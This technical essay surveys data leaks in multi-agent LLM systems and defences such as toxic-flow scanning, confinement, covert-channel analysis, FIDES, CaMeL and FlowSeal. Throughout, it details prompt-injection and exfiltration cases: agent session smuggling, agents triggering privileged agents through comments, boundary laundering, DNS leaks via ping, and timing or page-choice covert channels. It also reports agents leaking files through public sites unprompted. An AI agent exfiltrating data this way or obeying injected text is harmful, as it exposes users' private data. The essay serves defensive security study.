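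The data never left the company's system, and the person who saw it had a valid user account. A joint graph shows the leak only if the analyst labels the tool that edits tickets as a sink, which requires knowing who can read each ticket. The record-management agent would then have all three labels on its own, because other people write the tickets it reads. But its own graph would not show that a routine request to the categorising agent could trigger the record-management agent.

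By default, Now Assist puts agents that serve the same chat channel in one team and lets them discover each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. When The Hacker News (2025) reported this in November, AppOmni's Aaron Costello called the finding alarming because the behaviour was expected and not a bug. He recommends giving each task its own team and having a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends mail.

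### A comment that starts another agent

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two agents that were not meant to work together. Both ran in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. One agent sorted pull requests from the public and could only read, label and comment on them. The other started work only when a trusted contributor addressed it in a comment.

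However, the sorting agent posted its comments from an account with a trusted contributor's rights. In a copy of the system, Lisichkin showed that a hostile pull request could make the sorting agent write a comment that started the other agent and gave it instructions. The other agent's settings did not restrict its built-in tools, so it could run commands on its machine and take an access token stored there. With the token, an attacker could edit maintainers' comments and fake an approving review.

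Lisichkin reported this to Google on 2 June. Google made the repository more secure but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the attacker's code.

A joint graph could have shown this leak only if it included the command tool, which the maintainers apparently did not intend the agent to have, and an edge from posting a comment to starting another agent. The graph's author might easily have left out either one. The rule that only trusted contributors could start the privileged agent also gave its owners a reason to treat its instructions as safe.

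### An outside agent that asks questions

Agent2Agent is an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and hold conversations. An agent describes its abilities and network address in an agent card. An attacker could hide instructions in the card, and the model of an agent that reads it may follow them, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* explains.

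In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. In its demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for an investment portfolio and then for market news. The assistant passed the news request to an outside research assistant, which the attacker controlled. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions. The financial assistant's replies disclosed its system instructions, tools and session history.

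On an ordinary chat page, the user would probably have seen only the news summary. In another test, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge. Unit 42 had not seen such an attack in real use and does not consider it a flaw in the protocol.

The financial company could not have built a reliable joint graph, because the attacker controlled the outside agent and could describe it however he liked. But the financial assistant's own graph could have shown the leak. The tool that messages an outside agent is both a sink and an untrusted source, because sending a message discloses data and the reply can contain an attacker's text. As with fetch_page, any private source then completes a toxic flow.

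### Why secure parts can form an insecure whole

The contract leaked because the publishing agent's graph did not mark incoming messages as private. If it had, the agent's violation of noninterference would have been obvious, since different messages led to different public posts. In the 1980s, researchers studying secure computer systems identified a harder problem, in which two systems each satisfy a security condition, with the messages between them treated as private, but still leak when connected.

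In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988), Daryl McCullough studied which security properties still hold after such a connection. The difficulty arises even with a single bit of private data.

Let *x* be 1 if the employee has a job offer and 0 otherwise. The assistant flips a coin to choose *k*, which is 0 or 1, and the publishing agent flips another to choose *j*. They tell each other the results privately. Each then posts a number that the outsider can read:

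- The assistant posts *a* = *x* + *k* + *j* (mod 2).
- The publishing agent posts *b* = *k* + *j* (mod 2).

Here "mod 2" means that the result is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

Neither number reveals anything by itself. Whatever *x* and *j* are, the assistant's coin makes *a* equally likely to be 0 or 1. The publishing agent's coin does the same for *b*, whatever *k* is. Each agent therefore satisfies noninterference when tested alone. But the two posts depend on the same coins, so adding them cancels the coins out:

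*a* + *b* = *x* (mod 2).

For example, if *x* = 1, *k* = 0 and *j* = 1, then *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and their sum is 1. An outsider who reads both posts always learns whether there is a job offer.

This leak requires messages in both directions. If the publishing agent did not send *j* to the assistant, the assistant would post *x* + *k*, and the two posts would add up to *x* + *j*, which is as random as the publishing agent's coin flip. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's general conjecture that composition preserves noninterference when there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can affect what it later receives. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves noninterference.

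Another solution is to place a stricter requirement on each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, a property that limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. Any system made up of restrictive systems is also restrictive.

Later program-checking tools such as Jif and JSFlow have the same weakness. They enforce a form of noninterference that ignores information leaked by whether a program keeps running. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, show that two programs that each satisfy this condition can be insecure when run side by side.

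Office agents are unlikely to exchange coin flips, but their output is partly random, and they have feedback because an agent that delegates a task normally waits for the result. Even perfect tests of the assistant and the publishing agent separately therefore cannot establish that the pair is safe.

### Text that becomes an instruction

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in working agents. Each agent used CaMeL, a design whose planner, like SPA's, sees the user's request but no tool results. An instruction injected into a tool result therefore cannot add a step to that agent's plan.

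The researchers connected three such agents. An orchestrating agent received the user's request, a database agent looked up records, and a notification agent sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but a database record contained an injected instruction. The orchestrating and database agents' plans did not change, but the orchestrating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's own words. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

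Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes to another agent. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source, if a user can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another. Protecting the agents one at a time cannot prevent it.

One remedy splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and stored values, which the plan can use but the planner cannot see. An ordinary program rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If each agent also keeps to its own plan, untrusted text can't add a step anywhere in the hierarchy.

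The test of the remedy used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the split messages. The 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 attacks, all of which succeeded through boundary laundering. Because the difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, the proof and the demonstration are better evidence for the remedy than the benchmark is.

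On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

The guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan an agent follows, and the tests included no rules about where private data could go. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their program misses some implicit flows because of a flaw inherited from CaMeL.

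### Scanning all the agents together

Within one company, scanning all the agents together works well against many of these leaks, but the scan has to cover more than pairs. Suppose one agent reads strangers' mail, another searches the files and a third posts in public. Each pair lacks one of the labels needed for a toxic flow, but the three agents together have them all.

Simply pooling the tools would produce too many warnings, because almost any company has all three labels somewhere. The scan also needs to record which agents can pass data to which others. Unlike the tools inside a single agent, separate agents can pass data only where they are connected, so the edges between them help show which leaks are possible. For example, splitting ServiceNow agents into separate teams removes edges and can remove a toxic flow without removing any tools.

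A company can also protect the connections it keeps. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested attacks on a six-agent system and reports that signing messages and tracking their origin reduced injections between agents by 91%. As with signed notes, a signature alone would not have stopped the contract leak, because it would not show that a stranger's email had prompted the assistant's request.

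Someone who hears about changes to every agent has to keep the joint graph up to date. If marketing gives the publishing agent a new sink, the assistant becomes more dangerous even though its owner has changed nothing. Such changes can happen quickly. On 5 June 2026, three days after his first report to Google, Lisichkin reported a newly added pair of agents in the same repository, in which the public agent could again start the privileged one.

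A company usually has only a description of an outside agent, and whoever runs that agent can change the description at any time. A signed agent card confirms who issued the description, but a trusted agent can still come under an attacker's control. Auditing afterwards is also difficult. The program by Cai and colleagues can trace data through several agents, but it needs the full log of what they did, which another company may not share.

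The cautious approach is to label every message to the outside agent as a disclosure and every reply as untrusted. This requires no knowledge of the agent's tools and remains correct if they change. But every assistant that has private data and consults an outside agent then gets a warning, even one that only asks a courier's agent for a delivery time.

Replacing free text with a fixed form would reduce what such an assistant can disclose, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that a fixed format does not eliminate leaks. The paper also warns that data from many agents can combine into a leak that no single organisation can see. An airline's agent might learn that a company's directors are flying to a certain city, and a law firm's agent that the company wants advice on mergers in that city. Each message could be acceptable by itself, but anyone who obtained both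 could guess that the company was planning a takeover.

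## What a sound threat model has to add

Starting a threat model with an outside observer is safer than starting with a list of tools, because an analyst who starts with tools can overlook anything that is not one, such as a chat window, a saved note or another department's agent. The analyst picks an observer, lists everything that observer can see, and asks which private data could have changed each item.

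Suppose the company has removed post_to_channel from the office assistant. The assistant keeps its other five tools and can also send requests to the marketing department's publishing agent. The outsider owns a web server and can read the public chat channel, so he sees:

- the requests in his server's log, with their addresses, order and times
- the posts in the channel
- any mail that the employee sends him

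He cannot see the chat window, the notes or the messages between the two agents, so these matter only if they can affect something he does see.

This method is noninterference applied to one observation at a time, and it does not require an attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent uploaded data to a public paste site only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, agents that could not read each other's files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service, although they were supposed to use only local files. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, not following an attacker's instructions. TF001 requires an untrusted source, so it would not cover such a leak, but an analyst who asked what the public could see on those sites would find it.

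When counting leaks, the analyst also has to exclude whatever the outsider is allowed to learn. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this by adding an "allowed leakage" function to noninterference.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, distinguish the private data an agent uses from the part an attacker can recover from what the attacker observes. In their tests, attackers extracted nearly everything the agent had retrieved from memory, while leaks from document retrieval were frequent but often partial. Leaks through tools depended strongly on which outputs the system exposed. Their attacker talks to the agent directly, unlike the outsider here, but the results support starting a threat model from what the attacker can see rather than from where the data is stored.

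### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- A storage channel is something the program can write and the owner can later read, such as a temporary file.
- A legitimate channel is an output that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. The program could encode data in the exact amount.
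- A covert channel is not meant to carry information at all. For example, the program could vary how heavily it loads the computer, and the owner could measure the effect on his own program.

The office assistant has all three kinds of channel. Its notes are storage, and a web request is a legitimate channel, because the server must receive an address to return a page. The assistant can hide data in that channel by choosing which of several fixed pages to request, much as the program hides data in the bill. The delay between two requests is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, though later writers often use "covert" for some storage channels too.

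Lampson's rules for confinement apply to agents. A confined program must have no memory between calls, which rules out the notes. Any program it calls that the customer does not trust must also be confined, and this includes the publishing agent. For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. The customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or refuse it. Likewise, the employee could choose every web address before the agent read any mail.

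Masking works only for channels that someone has identified, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which one went unnoticed. Agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to have no contact with each other and only restricted network access, but they all used the same service to download software packages. The agents could write to this service, so it became a storage channel between them, and it could make internet requests on their behalf.

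### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a more systematic way to search for such channels. The analyst lists everything that more than one process can read or change, including things nobody thinks of as data containers, such as whether a file is locked. The analyst then lists every operation and marks whether it references (R) or modifies (M) each resource. Checking a condition counts as a reference, so an operation that writes to a file only when the file is locked references the lock.

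The analyst next adds indirect references. Suppose logging in references the password file and modifies the list of active users, and another operation references that list. The second operation then gets an R for the password file too, because the list might reveal something about a password. The analyst repeats this step until no more entries can be added.

Each row in the matrix below for the office assistant is an operation. For simplicity, the matrix leaves out the publishing agent's own web access.

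| Operation | Private data | Context | Notes | Chat display | Second agent's inbox | Server log | Public channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox, search_files, read_contacts | R | R, M | | | | | |
| fetch_page | | R, M | | | | M | |
| save_note | | R, M | M | | | | |
| New session loads the notes | | M | R | | | | |
| Model writes an answer | | R | | M | | | |
| Client loads an image | | | | R | | M | |
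| Employee clicks a link | | | | R | | M | |
| Assistant messages the second agent | | R, M | | | M | | |
| Second agent posts | | | | | R | | M |
| Outsider looks | | | | | | R | R |

Every tool call references the context because the model reads its context before deciding to make the call. This is the equivalent of Kemmerer's rule about conditions.

At first, the outsider's row has only two entries, for his server log and the channel. Three operations modify the log. One of them, fetch_page, references the context, and the other two reference the chat display, so the outsider gets an R for the context and the chat display. Tools that modify the context reference the private data, so he gets an R for the private data too. After the remaining steps, his row has an R in every column.

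The chains of entries behind that result include the leaks described so far:

- **Web request:** private data, context, server log.
- **Choice between two fixed pages:** the same chain. The call references the context even if the address contains nothing private.
- **Image or link preview:** private data, context, chat display, server log.
- **Clicked link:** the same chain as for an image, but the employee takes the last step.
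- **Saved note:** private data, context, notes, the context of a later session, server log.
- **Second agent:** private data, context, second agent's inbox, public channel.

An analyst can trace an attacker's instructions through the same matrix by adding rows for the outsider's emails and web pages. The instruction planted on Monday goes from a web page into the context, then into the notes, and from there into Tuesday's context.

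A chain shows only that a leak is possible. Kemmerer requires the analyst to find a realistic way for the sender and receiver to start and coordinate the communication, which he says takes imagination and insight. Prompt injection makes starting and coordinating the communication easier because the attacker can explain the scheme to the agent in ordinary language.

The matrix is also only as accurate as the description it is built from. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, reports a test on the Secure Xenix operating system. A matrix built from the system's manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that an automated analysis of the source code found for one internal variable, and a third for another. An analyst who fills in a matrix from tool descriptions could easily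 miss as many.

### Adding the missing parts to the graph

The same information can go into a labelled tool graph one addition at a time. The table starts with the five tools as the scanner first labelled them.

| Addition | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Sinks | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Network: fetch_page becomes a sink | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Client that loads images | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
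| Link that the employee may click | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Second agent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |

A threat model has to include the network as a party and identify who receives each request, including name lookups, whether or not the tool is described as read-only. The client needs its own node in the graph because it can send a request after the agent's last tool call.

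The clicked link makes the employee a release point, where private data can leave with someone's permission. The analyst has to record what the employee would see before clicking, because a click gives little meaningful permission if the address is hidden. The node for the second agent represents everything that agent can do with a message.

Adding time to the graph doubles the count, because the notes can bring both a stranger's instructions and private data into a new session. If stored labels show that every note in a session is trustworthy and contains nothing private, the count for that session falls back to 24.

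A limit in bits makes findings easier to compare, though it does not change how many there are. If the agent can write the web address that fetch_page visits, 100 random lowercase letters and digits carry about 517 bits. If it can only choose between two fixed pages, each visit carries at most one bit. Both versions of fetch_page are sinks, but a security team should probably prioritize the first.

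Finally, a sound threat model should count any unexamined tool as an untrusted source, a private source and a sink until someone shows otherwise. Installing one such tool would raise the count to 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, which would give users a strong incentive either to examine the tool or to ignore the scanner.

Even the count of 48 depends on what the analyst includes. The employee can paste in a stranger's letter, and the second agent can return a stranger's text. Counting these as untrusted sources would give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 findings. Since agents can also leak data by mistake, an analyst might ignore the untrusted sources and count the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a private source and a sink.

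### Missing leaks or flagging everything

The patched graph no longer misses the leaks in this example, but it flags almost any assistant that someone would want to use, even a chat window that has a memory but has read no email. Removing all five tools would still leave 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 findings, because the stored notes are both an untrusted source and a private one, and the client, the link and the second agent are still sinks.

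Earlier security analysts also had trouble with false alarms. Gligor describes an automated tool that reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. In an analysis of a secure system called SCOMP, 68 flows looked suspicious and 14 caused real covert channels. A more precise method, applied by hand to Secure Xenix, took two programmer-years.

More careful labelling cannot always solve this. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an add-on whose code always sends an email and whose plain-language instructions tell the model what to write. One version of the instructions specifies a fixed template and another tells the model to copy a password into the email, but the code and interface are the same in both.

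Li and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's evidence leads to the same judgement on a safe version and a leaking one, a sound gate has to keep checking both. The gate makes the same decision whenever the judgement is the same, so if it exempted the safe version, it would also exempt the leaking one. The theorem does not apply if the reviewer can tell the two apart from the evidence, for instance because the code fixes the text of the email.

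For an agent, most of the evidence that could tell the two versions apart appears only when the agent runs. Before then, an analyst can either accept the warnings or change the system so that fewer of them are true.

### Cutting a channel by design

The most reliable change is to remove an M from the matrix. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a "fence" that, by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, has removed every tool an injected instruction might call. A "session fence" restores the tools only in a new session.

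If a fence removed fetch_page and the second agent from the office assistant, the client and the link would remain as sinks because neither is a tool. The inbox and the notes would still be untrusted sources, so the graph would have 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 findings. The fence would also have to apply from the start of every session, because the notes might contain a stranger's text.

The company could instead divide the work between two kinds of session:

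- **Mail sessions** have the employee's mail, files and contacts but no web access or second agent. The client shows plain text, without images or links. There are no sinks, so there are no findings.
- **Web sessions** have fetch_page and the second agent but no private sources, so again there are no findings.

Notes may pass from web sessions to mail sessions but never back. A hostile note could still mislead the agent in a mail session, but the agent would have no way to send anything out. This division is stricter than the split between Monday and Tuesday sessions in the earlier example, because it also covers the notes and the client.

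The drawback is again that no single session can use both the inbox and the web. The employee has to transfer the relevant facts from one session to the other, and may include something private by mistake. But the employee chooses the words, and a request typed into a web session is short enough to read.

### Enforcing rules at the network

Some assistants need the web and private data in the same session. In that case, a program outside the agent can inspect what the agent sends. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that checking only tool calls can leave gaps. They describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that operate a browser. Rules about individual clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, so ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests they produce, using information from the websites' developers.

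Checks at this level can catch a request whether it comes from a tool, an image or a click, but they have to cover every kind of traffic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which Claude Code leaked secrets through ping, a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. Anthropic had required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping. The secrets went out in the name lookup that ping makes first, so a program that inspected only web requests would have missed them.

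The rules also have to apply on the network that the request leaves from. An employer's firewall cannot inspect a request sent from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak, or a link preview that a messaging company fetches. Inspecting network traffic also cannot show whether the contents of the inbox determined which of two harmless pages the agent opened.

### Limiting how much can leak

Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as an easier alternative to closing it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* applies this idea to agents. Its monitor gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a fixed rate, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the budget is used up.

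The right limit on how fast a channel can leak data depends on the secret. US government guidelines from the 1980s suggested eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible and reducing those that remained to at most 1 bit per second. Gligor notes that a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable in a system that processes 10,000 large satellite images, because an hour of leaking would reveal fewer than 20 of them. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If each key is in use for eight hours, he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

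Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, raises a deeper objection, which is that a limit on information need not limit harm. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer the most damaging fact in a file. A capable agent can work out which fact that is and spend its whole budget on it. He argues that a limit in bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

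- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared understanding they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

Prompt injection makes the first two conditions hard to rely on, because the attacker can name the fact he wants. Meeting the third condition for the employee's job offer, which contained about 0.08 bits on average in the earlier example, would mean closing the channel almost completely. A budget is therefore a good defence for a customer database but a poor one for a single fact such as a diagnosis.

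### Stating what the model leaves out

An analyst can also keep a narrow model and state its limits. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a system for authorising agents' tool calls, is fairly explicit about its own. The developer has to describe each tool's effects correctly and classify the sources, and the tools must have no undeclared effects. The formal results assume that the agent makes one call at a time. The paper also warns that a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote.

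A buyer can use such a list to see what to check. A company whose agent makes several calls at once would know that Agenra's results do not cover its agent. The makers of a tool scanner could publish a similar list of the matrix rows that their graph omits, such as the client, stored notes and other agents.

The statement has to describe the product people actually use. PACE's guarantee covers only the paths represented in its tool descriptions, and its search for disguised copies of a secret misses paraphrases, translations and secrets split into pieces. Li and colleagues also distinguish the version they proved results about from the version they tested, which can restore a call that the first check blocked. The tested version had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and lost at most three percentage points on ordinary tasks. But the proof does not fully cover that version,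 and the test results do not show how useful the proven version would be.

### The case for an incomplete scanner

A tool scanner's correct findings are useful even if it misses other leaks. Invariant Labs presents toxic flow analysis as a way to reduce an agent's attack surface, meaning the opportunities it gives an attacker, and that doesn't require finding every leak. Thoughtworks still described it as a primary technique in April 2026. A scan also takes far less work than a full matrix. In the GitHub case, a warning that the agent could connect public issues to private repositories would have been enough to prompt a safer configuration.

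Better scanners can also find things that people and simpler programs miss. When Zha and colleagues tested SCAN-MCP, 96.0% of the source and sink labels they inspected were correct. A comparison program that used only a language model found six confirmed chains of tools, while SCAN-MCP found those six and 13 more.

A page on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, calls it inconsistent to forbid programs to leak secrets through storage when they can still leak them through timing. The page proposes examining programs for hidden malicious code instead. That would not help much with an agent, because it can receive new instructions by email after its code has been examined.

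The inconsistency also matters less than it seems, because channels differ greatly in speed and difficulty. An attacker who can no longer use an image to steal several emails at once may have to spell out a password one page request at a time. Many will give up or make so many requests that someone notices. Closing the easy channels is therefore worthwhile even if a determined attacker could find another.

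A count of zero is dangerous when people take it to mean that an agent is safe. A company that connects an agent to its mail only because the scan found nothing is less safe than it would have been without the scanner. The same scan does no harm to a company that treats it as a list of problems to fix and assumes that there are others. A scanner's maker can encourage the second reading by replacing "no toxic flows" with a narrower result, such as "no toxic flows among these five tools in one session, assuming that the client loads nothing from outside".

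### Timing

Even the full matrix is limited, because Kemmerer's method works for storage channels but not for timing channels, according to UT Austin's lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels*. Kemmerer did give criteria for timing channels: the sender and receiver need access to the same resource and to a clock, the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits, and the two need a way to start and coordinate.

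The office assistant meets these criteria whenever it opens pages on the outsider's server. An injected instruction could make it wait ten seconds between two pages if the inbox contains a job offer and twenty if it does not. The assistant would request the same addresses in the same order either way. It may also leak information without any injected instruction, because a fuller inbox takes longer to summarise and delays its next request.

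Adding "time of the next request" to the matrix as another column would put an M in nearly every row, because every operation takes time. The outsider can read the times in his log, so the matrix would again connect him to everything, this time with little indication of which connections matter.

Researchers have disagreed about how much closing such channels slows a system. Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels had little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert ones reduced performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. One idea was to let each program see only a virtual clock that depended on its own activity. Lipner was unsure this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system. Gligor is more optimistic about a later variant called fuzzy time, which randomises the relation between the virtual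 clock and the real one. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5% to 6%, but it makes the channel noisier without closing it.

For an agent, the monitor described above can add a random delay to each message, which likewise only reduces the leak. It can do better by sending messages on a fixed schedule, with filler when there is nothing to send, so that their timing no longer depends on the private data. This could work between the assistant and the publishing agent, which might exchange one message a minute all day. It would not work for the open web, because the assistant would have to keep sending requests to every server it might visit, including the outsider's.

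## How well information-flow systems cover the missing leaks

Information-flow control attaches security labels to data while the agent runs, carries them along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each action. It can therefore block one request and allow another from the same tool, whereas a scan before the agent runs has to warn about everything its tools make possible. Information-flow control could close some of the gaps in a tool graph, but most such systems check only tool calls, and it is hard to know which labels a language model's output should carry.

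### Label explosion

In an ordinary program, an analyst can see that one value came from two others and give it their labels. A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced an output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption for now is that the output carries the labels of every input. This leads to label explosion, in which almost all data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

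Suppose the office assistant's labels list who may read each item. The employee and the doctor may read the doctor's email, and the employee and a lawyer may read a contract. Once the assistant has read both, anything it writes may go only to the employee, the one person on both lists, so it can no longer send a supplier the office's opening hours. If it has also fetched a web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted.

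*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions. Labels could include an estimate of how much an output reveals about each source. A program could change or remove one input and check whether the agent acts differently. Or researchers could trace the influence of each input inside the model. Existing systems mostly work around the problem, and the leaks they miss depend on the workaround.

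### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each piece of data has a list of permitted readers and a mark of trusted or untrusted. The simplest version of the method labels the agent's whole context:

1. The user's request enters the context as trusted and public.
2. Each tool result brings its own labels, and the program joins them to the context's labels.
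3. When the model proposes a tool call, the call and its inputs get the context's labels.
4. Ordinary code checks the call against a policy and blocks it if it fails.

The policy has two basic rules. An action with consequences requires a trusted context, and a message may go only to people allowed to read everything in it.

FIDES limits label explosion by keeping data out of the context. If a tool result would make the context's labels more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools extract information from it.

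Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to post a summary of the morning's mail. The planner calls read_inbox and receives only the name of a variable that holds the mail. The separate model writes the summary into a new variable, which inherits the mail's labels. The planner then passes this new variable to post_to_channel. An injected instruction in the mail could distort the summary but could not make the planner call another tool.

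The rule about readers would block this post, because the channel includes outsiders who aren't allowed to read the mail. But in their tests, Costa and colleagues used a more permissive rule for emails and chat messages, which allows such a message if the planner chose to send it in a trusted context. Under this rule, which they describe as a form of robust declassification, the agent could still post the wrong file by mistake.

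### The cost of FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the benchmark's four settings.

| Model | No protection | Labels on the whole context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 50% |
| o1 | 84% | 44% | 61% |

The middle column shows how much label explosion reduced task completion. The drop was largest in the Slack setting, where GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, and the stronger model recovered more of them, but the completion rate for FIDES with o1 was still 23 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

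Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero, not counting three cases that the benchmark scored as successes but the researchers discounted. However, the researchers had marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a company labelling its own data can't know which types future attacks will use.

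### Leaks outside the FIDES guarantee

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that no sequence of agent actions copies private data to a place where an outsider can see it. The guarantee does not cover implicit flows or timing. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid every call that an outsider can observe after any call that may have read private data.

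The simple version would often catch the job-offer leak anyway, because it gives each address the labels of everything the agent has read. Storing the two addresses in variables can remove this protection. Each address then keeps its public label when the planner uses it, even though private mail determined which one the planner picked.

FIDES also lets a policy treat short answers as less dangerous. A yes-or-no answer extracted from a stranger's email carries at most one bit, which is too little for an injected instruction. But a policy that released such answers could also reveal whether the inbox contains a job offer, which is the fact the employee wants to hide. The tests did not include this feature.

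FIDES also treats replies to the user as inconsequential and checks only tool calls, so it would not stop a summary that contains the outsider's image or invoice link. Costa and colleagues note that the check could cover replies too, but that would not be enough by itself, because the employee is allowed to read their own mail. The policy would also have to count the server that receives the image request as a reader.

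FIDES could stop fetch_page from sending out private data, the kind of leak *Silent Egress* measured, if someone wrote a rule for that tool. The FIDES paper acknowledges that searching the web can have effects that outsiders observe, but the policies it lists for its tests cover posting a web page and downloading a file, not reading a page.

In the formal model, stored data keeps its labels, so FIDES could still treat a hostile note saved on Monday as untrusted on Tuesday. However, system and user messages count as trusted by default. If the notes load as part of the system prompt, they count as trusted unless someone gives them a different label. A stranger's letter that an employee pastes into a message would also count as trusted, as would another agent's request that arrives as a user message.

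### CaMeL and typed programs

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. Like SPA, it writes its plan as a program before seeing any tool results. An interpreter then runs the program and enforces the security policy. A separate model processes untrusted data, and CaMeL checks permissions on the values that go into each tool (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*). For example, the interpreter can refuse to put a value from a private file into a web address.

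Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL does not prevent boundary laundering between agents. It also misses some implicit flows, so it seems better at stopping leaks of copied data than leaks through choices that depend on data.

Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance because the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category, along with 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of both its banking and Slack tasks. A plan can include branches for expected results, but it cannot easily provide for a file whose instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

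In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the model write new programs as results come in, but check each program before running it. The check uses Haskell's types, which specify both what kind of value a program produces and how it may affect the outside world. In one example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from a particular database. Only the function that reads the database can produce an entry of the required type, so a program that makes up an entry fails the check, and the model has to try again.

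This system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. Helper agents must follow the same policy as the agent that started them, or a stricter one, which helps against leaks between agents in one application. But the guarantee covers only code written in the typed language, so it would not cover a browser that displays the answer.

### FlowSeal

Shim and colleagues study an outsider who openly asks the agent for help, without using prompt injection. In one attack, the outsider asks the agent to clean up a shared page that mixes true and false records about someone. The agent deletes the false ones, so the outsider learns that the rest are true. This is an implicit flow because the agent never writes anything private. When the only defence was a carefully written prompt, the attack revealed 75.6% of the private items.

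Their defence, FlowSeal, puts the check in ordinary code between the model and its tools, so a confused model cannot skip it. The owner of the data, or a program, first registers the private records. When the agent tries to write or share something, the result depends on the recipient:

- Recipients whom the owner trusts receive it without a check.
- Recipients on a blocklist never receive anything.
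- For unknown recipients, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the private records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". It does not see the conversation, so the outsider cannot argue with it.

FlowSeal reduced the share of private items revealed by the clean-up attack to 2.3%. It reduced the shares revealed by two other attacks from 52.2% to 0.5% and from 43.8% to 2.2%. The researchers prove that private data can reach an unauthorised recipient through a checked write only if the separate model makes a mistake.

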